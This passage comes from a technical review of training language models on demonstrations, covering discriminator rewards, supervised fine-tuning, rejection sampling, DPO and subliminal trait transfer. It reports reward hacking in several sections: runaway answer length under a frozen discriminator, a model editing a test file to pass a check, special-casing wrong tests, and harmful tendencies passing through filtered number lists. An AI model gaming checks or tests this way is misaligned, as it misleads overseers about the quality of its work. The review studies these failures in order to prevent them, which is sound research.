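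They tried this with GPT-4's answers as demonstrations, using prompts about harmlessness for GPT-2 and about helpfulness for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The fine-tuned model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked one. Separate reward models trained elsewhere rated these choices above those of two other reward models, which used the demonstrations themselves as positive examples. The table shows how GPT-4 judged the first reward model's choices.

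| Compared with | Harmlessness, won / lost | Helpfulness, won / lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The fine-tuned model's ordinary answers | 68% / 18% | 93% / 3% |
| Answers picked by a reward model trained on preferences | 42% / 23% | 32% / 38% |

GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, so some of these wins may reflect a bias toward its own style. The method also removes only the differences that fine-tuning failed to transfer, because the likelihood ratio now measures everything that fine-tuning changed. If the demonstrations were long and fine-tuning made the answers longer, length still raises the score.

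Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, kept the demonstrations as positives but updated the reward repeatedly. They pair each demonstration y with the policy's own answer y′ to the same question, and treat the demonstration as the preferred one. The reward model minimizes the average of

−log σ(r(y) − r(y′)),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the previous section. They then train the policy on this reward, collect new answers and update the reward model again. A sufficiently flexible reward model again ranks answers by the likelihood ratio, so it has no protection against authorship cues.

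Two rounds of training on a set of dialogues called UltraChat still improved the policy, which started as a fine-tuned Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. Its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test, rose from 5.37 to 6.60. The reward model's results were more mixed on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

| Category | Starting model | After two rounds |
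| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 37.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder chat | 50.1% | 62.7% |
| Safety | 62.2% | 48.9% |
| Reasoning | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Average | 55.9% | 69.8% |

On safety, the reward model fell to about chance level, a loss that the average does not show. One plausible reason is that the UltraChat demonstrations are mostly helpful replies to harmless requests. If they contain hardly any refusals, a refusal looks unlike a demonstration even when it is the better answer.

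### PARED

Another way to control which differences a discriminator can use is to restrict its inputs. PARED, a method by Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, describes each answer by eight named features. Two are helpfulness and harmlessness scores from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, five are the proportions of automatically derived topics, and the last is length. The discriminator is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products, and the reward is log D.

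Wiliński and colleagues show that it is optimal for such a simple discriminator to output ½ for everything exactly when the policy and the demonstrations have the same averages for all the features, squares and products. The reward then no longer distinguishes the policy from the demonstrator, whatever other differences remain.

In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. The policy was a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, and each audience had its own discriminator. The researchers compared keeping the discriminator frozen during training with refitting it on a mixture of the original data and the policy's recent answers.

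The frozen discriminator produced the runaway answers mentioned at the start of the report. Length, measured in units of 2,048 tokens, had a weight of +2.57 for adults and +3.75 for children, and its square had weights of +2.75 and +0.88. Ignoring the products of length with other features, going from 574 to 1,480 tokens adds about 2.4 to an adult answer's log odds of being a demonstration, which multiplies the odds by more than ten. The demonstrations averaged only 532 tokens, but because the weights on length and its square are positive, this part of the score keeps rising beyond that length.

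By the end, the AUC on held-out data fell to 0.076, so a policy answer outscored a demonstration about 92% of the time. The policy's answers can't resemble the demonstrations more than the demonstrations themselves do, so an AUC far below 0.5 shows that the policy is exploiting the reward.

Refitting prevented this. When the policy's answers become longer than the demonstrations, length becomes evidence against an answer, as in the worked example when 90% of the pool was long. The average answer grew from 553 to 648 tokens, and the AUC stayed near 0.54.

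The next table shows how often a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, preferred each trained model's answers to those of the original Qwen model, excluding ties. It preferred the answers of the model trained with supervised fine-tuning alone 79.0% of the time.

| Starting point and features | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned model, with length | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuned model, without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |
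| Original model, with length | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Original model, without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |

Training the fine-tuned model on the frozen reward that included length undid much of the gain from fine-tuning. Deleting length from the reward repaired nearly all of the damage without any refitting, but this only works if someone knows which feature to delete. Refitting doesn't require that knowledge, although the new discriminator can still only correct for features it receives. The failure also depended on the starting model, since answers did not lengthen in the same way when training began from the original model.

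It is less clear that the policy improved by becoming more like the demonstrations. In the refitted run from the fine-tuned model, the distance between the two sets of features grew from 0.0075 to 0.0236 on the researchers' measure, even as the judge's verdicts improved. The helpfulness and harmlessness scores may explain much of the improvement. They come from a model already trained to tell good answers from bad ones, so PARED does not rely on approved examples alone. Yet simply maximizing the average of the two scores lowered the fine-tuned Qwen model's result to 73.8%. With a Gemma model as the policy, however, maximizing the average did better than PARED, at 75.9% compared with 61.8%.

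In a separate experiment, discriminators were much better at telling two models' answers apart than at ranking one model's answers. Discriminators trained to separate GPT-5.1's demonstrations from GPT-OSS-20B's answers had AUCs of 0.83 for adults and 0.91 for children. But when they picked the best of 16 answers by GPT-OSS-20B, the judge preferred the pick to a random alternative only 58% of the time. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 answers were too similar for selection to help much. Distinguishing GPT-5.1's demonstrations from its own answers to a neutral prompt was also harder, with an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.88 when the answers came from different models. Much of the discriminators' success may therefore have come from recognizing which model wrote an answer, although the neutral answers may also have been closer to the demonstrations in quality.

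All the demonstrations came from AI models, and the win rates come from a single judge, which may favor certain styles and lengths. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence of how a length preference arises and how to suppress it than that people would prefer the results.

### A correctness check and a human-likeness score

Some tasks come with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Training on the check alone ignores everything it doesn't measure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine it with a discriminator in a method called VARL. The reward is

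R = C · D(φ(y)),

where C is 1 if answer y passes the check and 0 if it fails, φ extracts chosen features, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an answer with those features is a demonstration and not the policy's own. The discriminator keeps training alongside the policy, and sees only policy answers that pass.

Multiplication ensures that no wrong answer earns more than a correct one, but only because D is never negative. For example, a correct answer that looks machine-written, with D = 0.2, earns 0.2, while a wrong answer earns 0. If the reward used log(D/(1 − D)) instead, the correct answer would earn −1.39, and the policy would earn more by answering incorrectly.

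**Bug fixing.** The demonstrations were people's repairs of faulty Python programs, and such repairs tend to change very little code. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on the tests alone became accurate, but it rewrote programs from scratch despite instructions not to. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as high as training on the tests alone did, and its edits were close in size to people's.

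For stories, the check was a language model's judgment of whether a story was better than one written by a person. VARL raised the win rate from 2% to 22%, as judged by a different model. Training on the first model's judgments alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories.

The model had to combine a few numbers to reach a target and return its solution together with an unchanged test file. The check was flawed because it used the returned test file, so the model could also pass by editing the test. After fine-tuning and then training on the check alone, the model cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. VARL reduced cheating to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%.

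In the last result, cheating fell to 1% even though 10% of the demonstrations cheated. Suppose half of the policy's passing answers are cheats. The ideal discriminator then gives a cheat 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 and an honest answer 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64, so honest answers score higher. The two scores are equal when 10% of the passing answers are cheats, and below that level the ideal discriminator gives cheats the higher score. Matching the demonstrations therefore explains why cheating became rarer, but not why it fell below 10%. With more cheating in the demonstrations, the protection might be much weaker.

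The most informative test removed the check and trained the policy on the discriminator alone. In bug fixing, the policy learned to make small edits like a person's, but its accuracy did not improve. On the number task it rarely cheated but hardly got better at finding solutions, and its stories won only slightly more often. All the repairs in the bug-fixing demonstrations were correct, so correctness was the intended feature and the small size of the edits was incidental. Damani and colleagues explain that the size of an edit is directly visible in the demonstrations, whereas correctness is only implicit. If the discriminator had learned to recognize correct code, its score could have replaced the check.

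When the discriminator read whole stories, it too relied heavily on length as a shortcut, and the policy's stories swung between long and short during training. Giving the discriminator a short description of each story's plot, style and tone made training more stable and raised the judge's scores. As in PARED, people had to decide in advance which properties to compare.

Some discriminators may not share this failure to learn correctness. VARL's discriminator was a copy of the policy with a classifier attached, and it scored code without first reasoning about it. RARO instead trains a reasoning model as both policy and critic, and the critic compares an expert's answer with the policy's. Damani and colleagues report that RARO performs strongly without a task-specific check. A critic that can work through a problem could notice an error that a classifier would miss, but the objective doesn't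 prevent it from also judging by style.

Energy-based fine-tuning, as Wiliński and colleagues describe it, uses no discriminator. It computes features from the internal activations of a frozen language model and rewards the policy for matching their average values in the demonstrations. If the policy overshoots an average, the reward pushes it back, whereas a frozen discriminator with a positive weight on length would keep rewarding longer outputs. But the frozen model determines which properties have to match, so if its features barely reflect correctness, matching their averages won't teach the policy to be correct.

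## Fine-tuning on approved answers

Supervised fine-tuning needs no discriminator or reward model. It trains the policy directly to predict each demonstration, token by token.

### What the objective rewards

For a question x and an approved answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, training maximizes

Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the next token. Averaged over many demonstrations, the loss is H(p_ex) + KL(p_ex ‖ π), as in the section on text filters, so training minimizes the divergence between the demonstrations and the policy's answers. In the worked example, the ideal policy would write long answers 80% of the time and wrong answers 10% of the time. Tone, length and layout are targets in the same way as substance. But the objective gives no credit for exceeding the demonstrations' length, as a frozen discriminator can.

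The policy computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. A training step raises the demonstrated token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. Training therefore compares the demonstrated token with the policy's own predictions, and demonstrated tokens that the policy predicted poorly change the scores more.

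| Token | Probability before training | Loss, −log p | Push on its score, 1 − p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sure | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.98 |
| , | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| the | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| capital | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Canberra | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

"Sure" accounts for 80% of the loss and "Canberra" for less than 5%, although only "Canberra" makes the answer correct. If the policy had given "Canberra" a probability of 0.02, the two tokens would contribute equally to the loss. So the objective corrects factual errors, but gives them no more weight than a missing "Sure". Repetition widens the difference, because a thousand demonstrations that begin with "Sure" would all push the policy the same way, while each fact may appear only once.

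### Causal confusion

Robotics researchers encountered this problem before language models became common. A policy that imitates a driver may learn that a stopped car stays stopped. Suppose a recording at ten frames per second shows a car waiting 30 seconds at a red light. The rule "if the speed is zero, stay" is right for 299 of the 300 frames, but a car that follows it never starts moving again.

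De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, identified this as a fundamental problem of imitation. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, describe its signature as low loss on recorded data but poor behavior once the policy is in control. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) summarizes the remedy De Haan and colleagues proposed, which is to split observations into separate factors, train a policy that can work with any assumption about which factors matter, and test these assumptions in the environment. Each assumption corresponds to a subset of the factors, so ten factors give 1,024 possibilities. De Haan and colleagues validated the remedy only in simplified settings.

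The problem remains open. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that each known case has needed its own fix, and that the general remedy, asking the expert for more labels while the policy runs, is expensive. It also describes a shortcut, copying part of the input, that satisfies the imitation objective exactly, so no amount of additional data would remove it. Some researchers instead attribute the problem to the difference between the recorded situations and those the policy creates.

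### Copying style and copying skill

In 2023, many developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reporting that the results nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge and programming, training on more of ChatGPT's answers did not improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. When asked about a machine learning algorithm, one fine-tuned model copied the structure of ChatGPT's answer, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but got the facts wrong.

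Imitation can transfer more than style. When Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 6,000 questions and answers resembling one factual test, accuracy on that test rose close to ChatGPT's. Larger base models also did better. The researchers argue that a small set of conversations can't supply knowledge the base model lacks, but that the style of those conversations is easy to copy.

More recent student models imitate a teacher's written-out reasoning as well as its answers, and they gain accuracy. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared six students of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with instruction-tuned versions of the same underlying models. The students averaged 90.0% on a set of reasoning tasks, against 85.7% for the comparison models, and scored 96.4% against 83.9% on syllogisms.

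The students were worse than the teacher and the comparison models at matching effort to difficulty. The correlation between the length of a model's reasoning and the time people took on the same problem was 0.64 for the teacher, 0.53 for the comparison models and 0.34 for the students. The students also used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as the comparison models. Hu and colleagues conclude that students learn to write at length without learning when length helps. The comparison models may not be the exact starting points of the distillation, which weakens the evidence that imitation destroyed an ability the students once had.

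Other studies describe similar habits. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) reports that small students sometimes repeat themselves or reconsider so often that they never give an answer. *ReJump* (2025) finds more exploring and checking in students than in their base models, but also more overthinking and forgetting. A student may therefore do worse than its base on a standard mathematics test but better on a number puzzle that rewards trying many options. The form of a reasoning trace also affects how easily a student learns from it. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) makes traces harder to learn from by moving each conclusion ahead of its reasoning, because models struggle to state a conclusion before working it out.

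Real training can also overshoot the demonstrations, which the ideal objective would not do. In *Asking Back* (2026), researchers planted conversational habits, such as ending with a clarifying question, in a Llama teacher's answers. Students from three model families picked them up. When the teacher showed a habit in about 20% of its answers, one student showed it about 1.8 times as often as the teacher. When every teacher answer had the habit, the same student showed it only 0.8 times as often. (Traits that no reader can find in the text can also pass to students, by a different route.)

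### Rejection sampling

A model can also supply its own demonstrations. In *rejection sampling*, it writes several answers to each question, a program or reward model selects the good ones, and developers continue fine-tuning the model on those. Lambert notes that little has been published about how developers choose the questions or the reward model.

The filter sees wrong answers, but the objective is still positive-only. The loss contains only the survivors, and every token in a survivor counts as approved. If the filter keeps exactly the correct answers, the target for each question is

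p_kept(y | x) = π(y | x) / P(correct | x) for correct y, and 0 otherwise.

Every correct answer to a question gains by the same factor, so one ideal round creates no preference among them.

Pooling the questions changes this, because more answers to easy questions pass the filter. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, sampled 192 answers to each of 100 counting problems. The 34 hard problems supplied only 595 of the 7,961 answers that passed, or 7.5%. Any habit that suits easy problems, such as skipping intermediate steps, would dominate such a training set.

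### Steps that did not produce the answer

A correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, give the example of Betty, who wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents twice that. The model correctly adds up $45 in gifts, then writes that Betty needs 100 × 2 = $200 in total. It doesn't use this figure, but calculates that she needed another $50 before the gifts and correctly concludes that she is $5 short. A filter that checks only the final answer keeps the solution, and fine-tuning makes the $200 step more likely on other problems, where it may lead to a wrong answer.

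The researchers fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then sampled 100 new solutions per problem from the fine-tuned model and kept up to four correct ones. Training on these worked as well as doubling the number of synthetic problems. Training on even one self-written solution per problem worked better than training on the stronger models' solution, probably because text close to a model's own is easier for it to fit. But as the researchers added more self-written solutions to the same problems, accuracy leveled off, and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it eventually fell.

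To find the responsible steps, they cut a solution off after each step and had the model complete it many times. The share of completions that reach the right answer measures how promising the partial solution is. A step's *advantage* is the change in this share from before the step to after it. If the share falls from 80% to 50%, the advantage is −0.3. The $200 step had a low advantage.

They also tested the explanation directly by taking correct solutions and inserting steps that usually led to wrong answers, while keeping the final answers correct. A model trained on these solutions did worse than the fine-tuned model that had supplied the steps, and it often produced more such steps.

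Their remedy uses wrong solutions and *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains on pairs consisting of a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. It minimizes

−log σ(β · log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β · log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)]),

where π_ref is the model before this stage and β controls how far the policy may move from it. For each problem, Setlur and colleagues sampled eight wrong solutions and estimated, after every step, the chance that at least one of five completions would succeed. They cut each solution at the first step where this chance was lowest and used the truncated version as the rejected answer. A fuller version also rejects correct solutions cut at a spurious step, which reduced errors further.

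This matched fine-tuning on eight times as many synthetic problems. The eightfold gain is in data efficiency, and accuracy improved much less. In the fitted curves, the error rate falls as D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on the harder MATH set, where D is the number of problems. Eight times the data therefore removes about 27% of errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH.

Adding wrong solutions was not enough to produce the gain. Pairing whole correct solutions with whole wrong ones gave no improvement over plain fine-tuning, because such pairs also reward the spurious steps in correct solutions and penalize the sound steps in wrong ones. Some of the gain may come from the step-by-step estimates themselves, since rejection sampling used only the final answer. These estimates can also be wrong when the model has memorized its training problems, because it then succeeds despite a spurious step, making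 the step look useful. In a simplified planning task, training with contrast did not help a model that had already trained too long on correct answers.

### Planted features

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted irrelevant patterns in training data and compared fine-tuning with methods that also use rejected answers. They trained Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and put the pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples. The table shows average accuracy on normal test questions.

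| Pattern in the approved answers | Fine-tuning, 10% → 90% | DPO, 10% → 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics: contain a certain common word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% |
| Mathematics: every result is from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% |
| Questions about a document: contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% |
| Questions about a document: all are "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% |

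The planted words and dates barely affected accuracy under either method. Accuracy under fine-tuning collapsed when nearly all the approved answers were refusals, because fine-tuning trains the model to imitate them. The researchers conclude that no method is best everywhere, since DPO did better in mathematics and fine-tuning did better on documents.

The experiment measured only accuracy, so it provides less evidence about unintended preferences than one would expect from its design. A model that put a date in every answer could still score well. Fine-tuning also made three passes through the data to DPO's one, at nearly seven times the learning rate, so the DPO models may have learned the patterns less partly because their training changed them less.

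The rejected answers also gave DPO no training signal to ignore a planted word, since they never contained it. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) shows why in a simple model where an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. DPO's loss then depends only on the difference between the two answers' features. If every preferred answer has a date and no rejected one does, the date predicts which answer is preferred just as well as correctness does.

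### Rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones

Reinforcement learning with an automatic check normally uses both correct and wrong answers. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested each separately by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on only its correct answers or only its wrong ones. The table shows how often at least one of k attempts solved a problem from the MATH test set.

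| Training | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.2% | 88.4% | 96.9% |
| Reward correct answers | 74.1% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| Penalize wrong answers | 75.7% | 90.1% | 96.9% |
| GRPO, which does both | 76.3% | 88.4% | 95.5% |
| Both, with rewards at one-tenth weight | 76.6% | 90.2% | 96.7% |

Rewarding correct answers made the model more likely to solve a problem in a single attempt but left it unable to solve some problems it had occasionally solved before. Penalizing wrong answers improved single-attempt accuracy similarly without this loss.

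Rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones are mathematically the same objective, because the probabilities of correct and wrong answers add up to 1. The difference in results must come from how training approximates each objective with a few sampled answers. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra half the time and by trial and error half the time, always correctly. Eight samples split evenly between the methods only 27% of the time. Otherwise, rewarding the samples favors whichever method happened to appear more often, which makes that method more likely to dominate the next batch. Penalizing wrong answers has no effect in this example because there are none. When there are some, the penalty spreads their probability over the other answers according to how likely each one already was.

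The advantage of penalties does not hold for every model. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that combining rewards and penalties worked best. One model eventually produced garbled text when trained with penalties alone, and learned to guess answers without working through the problem when trained with rewards alone. Lucky guesses pass the check as easily as sound solutions, so the approved answers included guesses.

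Training on wrong answers does not guarantee variety either. According to *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), this kind of reinforcement learning generally leaves a model no more likely, or even less likely, to solve a problem when given many attempts. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026), one measure of variety among correct GSM8K solutions fell from 0.59 to 0.38 after GRPO.

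Positive-only training can come close to GRPO in accuracy. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated rejection sampling with fresh answers from the current model. An improved version averaged 56.1% on three mathematics tests, compared with 56.3% for GRPO. It learned faster at first, but its answers quickly lost variety and GRPO eventually overtook it. Problems on which every sampled answer was wrong harmed training. Ignoring those problems gave GRPO most of its advantage over a simpler method that also uses wrong answers.

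Chaudhry found a much larger gap between rejection sampling and GRPO. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was 67.3% accurate when it always chose the most probable token. After rejection sampling, its accuracy was between 65.9% and 69.6%, depending on the problem set, while GRPO reached 74.3% to 78.8%. One reason may be that all the approved answers came from the model as it was before training. Yet three rounds of fresh sampling recovered only 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap. GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning from wrong answers.

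Rejection sampling did change the format of the model's answers, as more had an explicit answer line and fewer ran past the length limit. The model's accuracy, measured with tokens chosen at random according to their probabilities, rose from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. But a control run that rewarded any complete answer in the right format, correct or not, raised accuracy to 60.3%. Better formatting could therefore explain the whole gain from rejection sampling. The study covers one model and one artificial task.

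### What the pretrained model already knows

The case for fine-tuning on approved answers is that the examples don't have to define good answers from scratch. Before fine-tuning, Chaudhry's model solved 98% of a sample of test problems at least once in 64 attempts, so it needed reliability more than new knowledge. A pretrained model has also seen many questions answered in different styles, so it may treat an opening word shared by the approved answers as incidental. With such assumptions from pretraining, a model can learn what makes an answer good from a few examples.

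A language model that has read about smoking and lung cancer may answer a question about them from that association, even when the answer should depend on the structure of the problem and not on the events it mentions. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, addressed this in tasks that require reasoning about causes or logical rules. They had another language model replace each event with a placeholder, assigned random capital letters to the placeholders, and fine-tuned models with about 3 billion parameters on 100 of these altered problems with worked solutions. These models outperformed both larger models and models trained with ordinary fine-tuning, including on problems with unfamiliar events.

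This supports using small curated sets, but the pretrained model's assumptions were also part of the problem. The examples worked because Gui and Ji knew which feature to randomize. They cite a proof that without such extra information, a learner can't tell spurious features from causal ones well enough to guarantee success on new kinds of data. Tone and length are harder to randomize than event names because someone has to write several good versions of each answer.

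## Traits that pass through filtered demonstrations

Even thorough inspection may not make fine-tuning on approved answers safe. A careful reader could have found the stray $200 step in the solution about Betty's wallet, but a model can also pick up a trait from text in which no reader can find it. It can also learn to cheat from demonstrations that all end honestly.

### Honest solutions written under a bad instruction

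In 2025, three AI safety researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simple Python problems with a few test cases each. One test in every problem was wrong. For example, a test might require the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 to be 20. A program could pass all the tests only by special-casing, which means returning the wrong value for that particular input. The experiment had four steps:

1. A system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's request) told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case. Another language model, acting as judge, found special-casing in 28% of the solutions.
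2. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem and kept only honest ones. They also read many by hand and removed two or three special-cased solutions that the judge had missed. The final dataset had 146 examples.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the system prompt, so each one was an ordinary request followed by an honest solution.
4. They tested the trained model on new problems of the same kind, both with and without the system prompt.

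The trained model special-cased significantly more often than the original. When the researchers instead left the system prompt in the honest training examples, the rate fell.

They attribute the increase to the reasoning the model wrote before each solution. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. In one trace, the model considered adding a condition to satisfy the wrong test, then wrote correct code anyway. Training reinforced this kind of reasoning along with the honest solution.

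The two effects can work in opposite directions. Suppose a model thinks about the tests in 10% of its answers, and special-cases in 40% of those answers and 5% of the others, for an overall rate of 8.5%. Training on honest solutions halves both rates but raises the share of answers that consider the tests to 50%. The overall rate then rises to 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2.5% = 11.25%. If the model had already thought about the tests in half its answers, its overall rate would have fallen from 22.5% to 11.25%.

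Results from other OpenAI models fit this account. After training on the same examples, GPT-4o special-cased more often, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had high rates to begin with, did so less often. In every model, removing the system prompt for training still led to more special-casing than leaving it in.

Critics said the result is less surprising if the reasoning openly discusses gaming the tests. The researchers responded by publishing ten random examples, and considered two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. They agreed that training on the code alone would be a valuable test, but did not report running it. The experiment therefore shows that filtering by outcome is not enough, but a filter that also checked the reasoning might have worked.

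Another critic suspected that the filter had removed the problems where cheating comes naturally, leaving mostly cases where the model talked about cheating but had little opportunity to do it. The researchers replied that sampling each problem ten times makes this less likely. If the model special-cases a problem 80% of the time, one sample yields an honest solution 20% of the time, but ten samples yield at least one 89% of the time.

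The choice of baseline also drew criticism. The researchers reported that training on their honest examples produced nearly as much special-casing as ordinary training on solutions that all special-cased. But the ordinary training kept the system prompt, so the model may have learned to special-case only when told to. This objection seems right, though it doesn't affect the comparison with the original model.

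The dataset was small but practical to check by hand. The effect also appeared in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs, so no judge was needed. Still, both versions used the same kind of coding task, and the researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat on tests.

### What filtering leaves unchanged

The effect of the missing system prompt can be written as a likelihood ratio. Let π(y | x) be the model's probability of giving answer y to request x, and π(y | x, s) its probability under system prompt s. As in rejection sampling, filtering scales up all the approved answers by the same factor, so for every answer y that passes,

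p_kept(y | x) / π(y | x) = [π(y | x, s) / π(y | x)] · 1/P(pass | x, s).

The student starts at π(y | x), so training raises the probability of whatever the system prompt made more common among the approved answers, whether or not a reader would notice it. Without an extra prompt, the bracketed ratio is 1. The problem arises when the model that produced the demonstrations has a different prompt or different weights from the student.

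### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an extreme case, which they called *subliminal learning*. They gave a teacher model a system prompt saying that it loved owls, then asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers in the requested format. Then they took a student model, which started as a copy of the same base model, and fine-tuned it on the remaining lists without the system prompt.

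*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the students in this experiment named the owl as their favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Traits also passed through code and written-out mathematical reasoning. Number lists from a teacher with broadly harmful tendencies transmitted those tendencies too, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

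### The argument from shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation, as Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarize it, is that imitating a teacher's outputs moves a student toward the teacher if both started from the same weights. A simplified derivation shows why. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, and suppose the teacher acquired its trait through a small change Δ. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of small weight changes on the outputs the student imitates, such as its predictions for numbers. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

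δ = η · JᵀJΔ,

where η is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

Δ · δ = η · ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs. If Δ was a small gradient step that strengthened the trait, δ also strengthens it, unless JΔ is zero.

Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, both starting at 0. Its score for owls is u + v, and its score for some number is u − 3v. Training the teacher on owls raises both weights to 0.1, which changes its number score to −0.2. A student that takes a step of size η = 0.1 toward this number score changes u by −0.02 and v by +0.06, so its owl score rises by 0.04. If a different student's number score were u + 3v, the same training target would lower u by 0.02 and v by 0.06, so its owl score would fall by 0.08.

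Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. As *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains, the network has extra outputs that the teacher's training ignores. The student learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise, and never trains on digits or labels. Zhang and Chen repeated this in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) with a student and teacher that started from the same weights, and the student recognized digits almost as well as the teacher.

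But shared weights are not enough to pass on a trait that barely affects the imitated outputs. Zhang and Chen also trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students to match its outputs on digits alone. A narrow, fully connected network acquired the confusion at about 41% of the teacher's rate, while convolutional networks, which are standard for images, acquired almost none of it.

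The theorem also covers only a single step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees the overlap will stay positive as the student's weights change, though its experiments on digits suggest that it does.

In the owl experiment, the teacher and student had identical weights and only their prompts differed, so the theorem doesn't directly apply. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap with evidence that the trait prompt acts much like a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activations. Removing this vector while the teacher wrote its numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Adding it without the trait prompt was enough to cause transfer. Fine-tuning gave the student a similar vector, and undoing that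 change removed more than half of the trait behavior. This could also explain why some traits fail to transfer, since a preference for an animal did not transfer when that animal's vector could not shift the model's preference.

### The dispute over low-rank adapters

Many of these experiments used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. The addition is the product of two thin matrices, and its *rank* is their shared dimension. A 4,000 × 4,000 matrix has 16 million weights, but a rank-8 addition to it has only 64,000 trainable weights.

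In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 10,000 number lists at different LoRA ranks. The original model named cats 9.5% of the time. After training on lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, it named them 10.7% of the time at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8, 12.3% at rank 32 and 1.2% at rank 256. Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, did not transfer the trait, and Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with this method. Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is a fragile product of LoRA settings.

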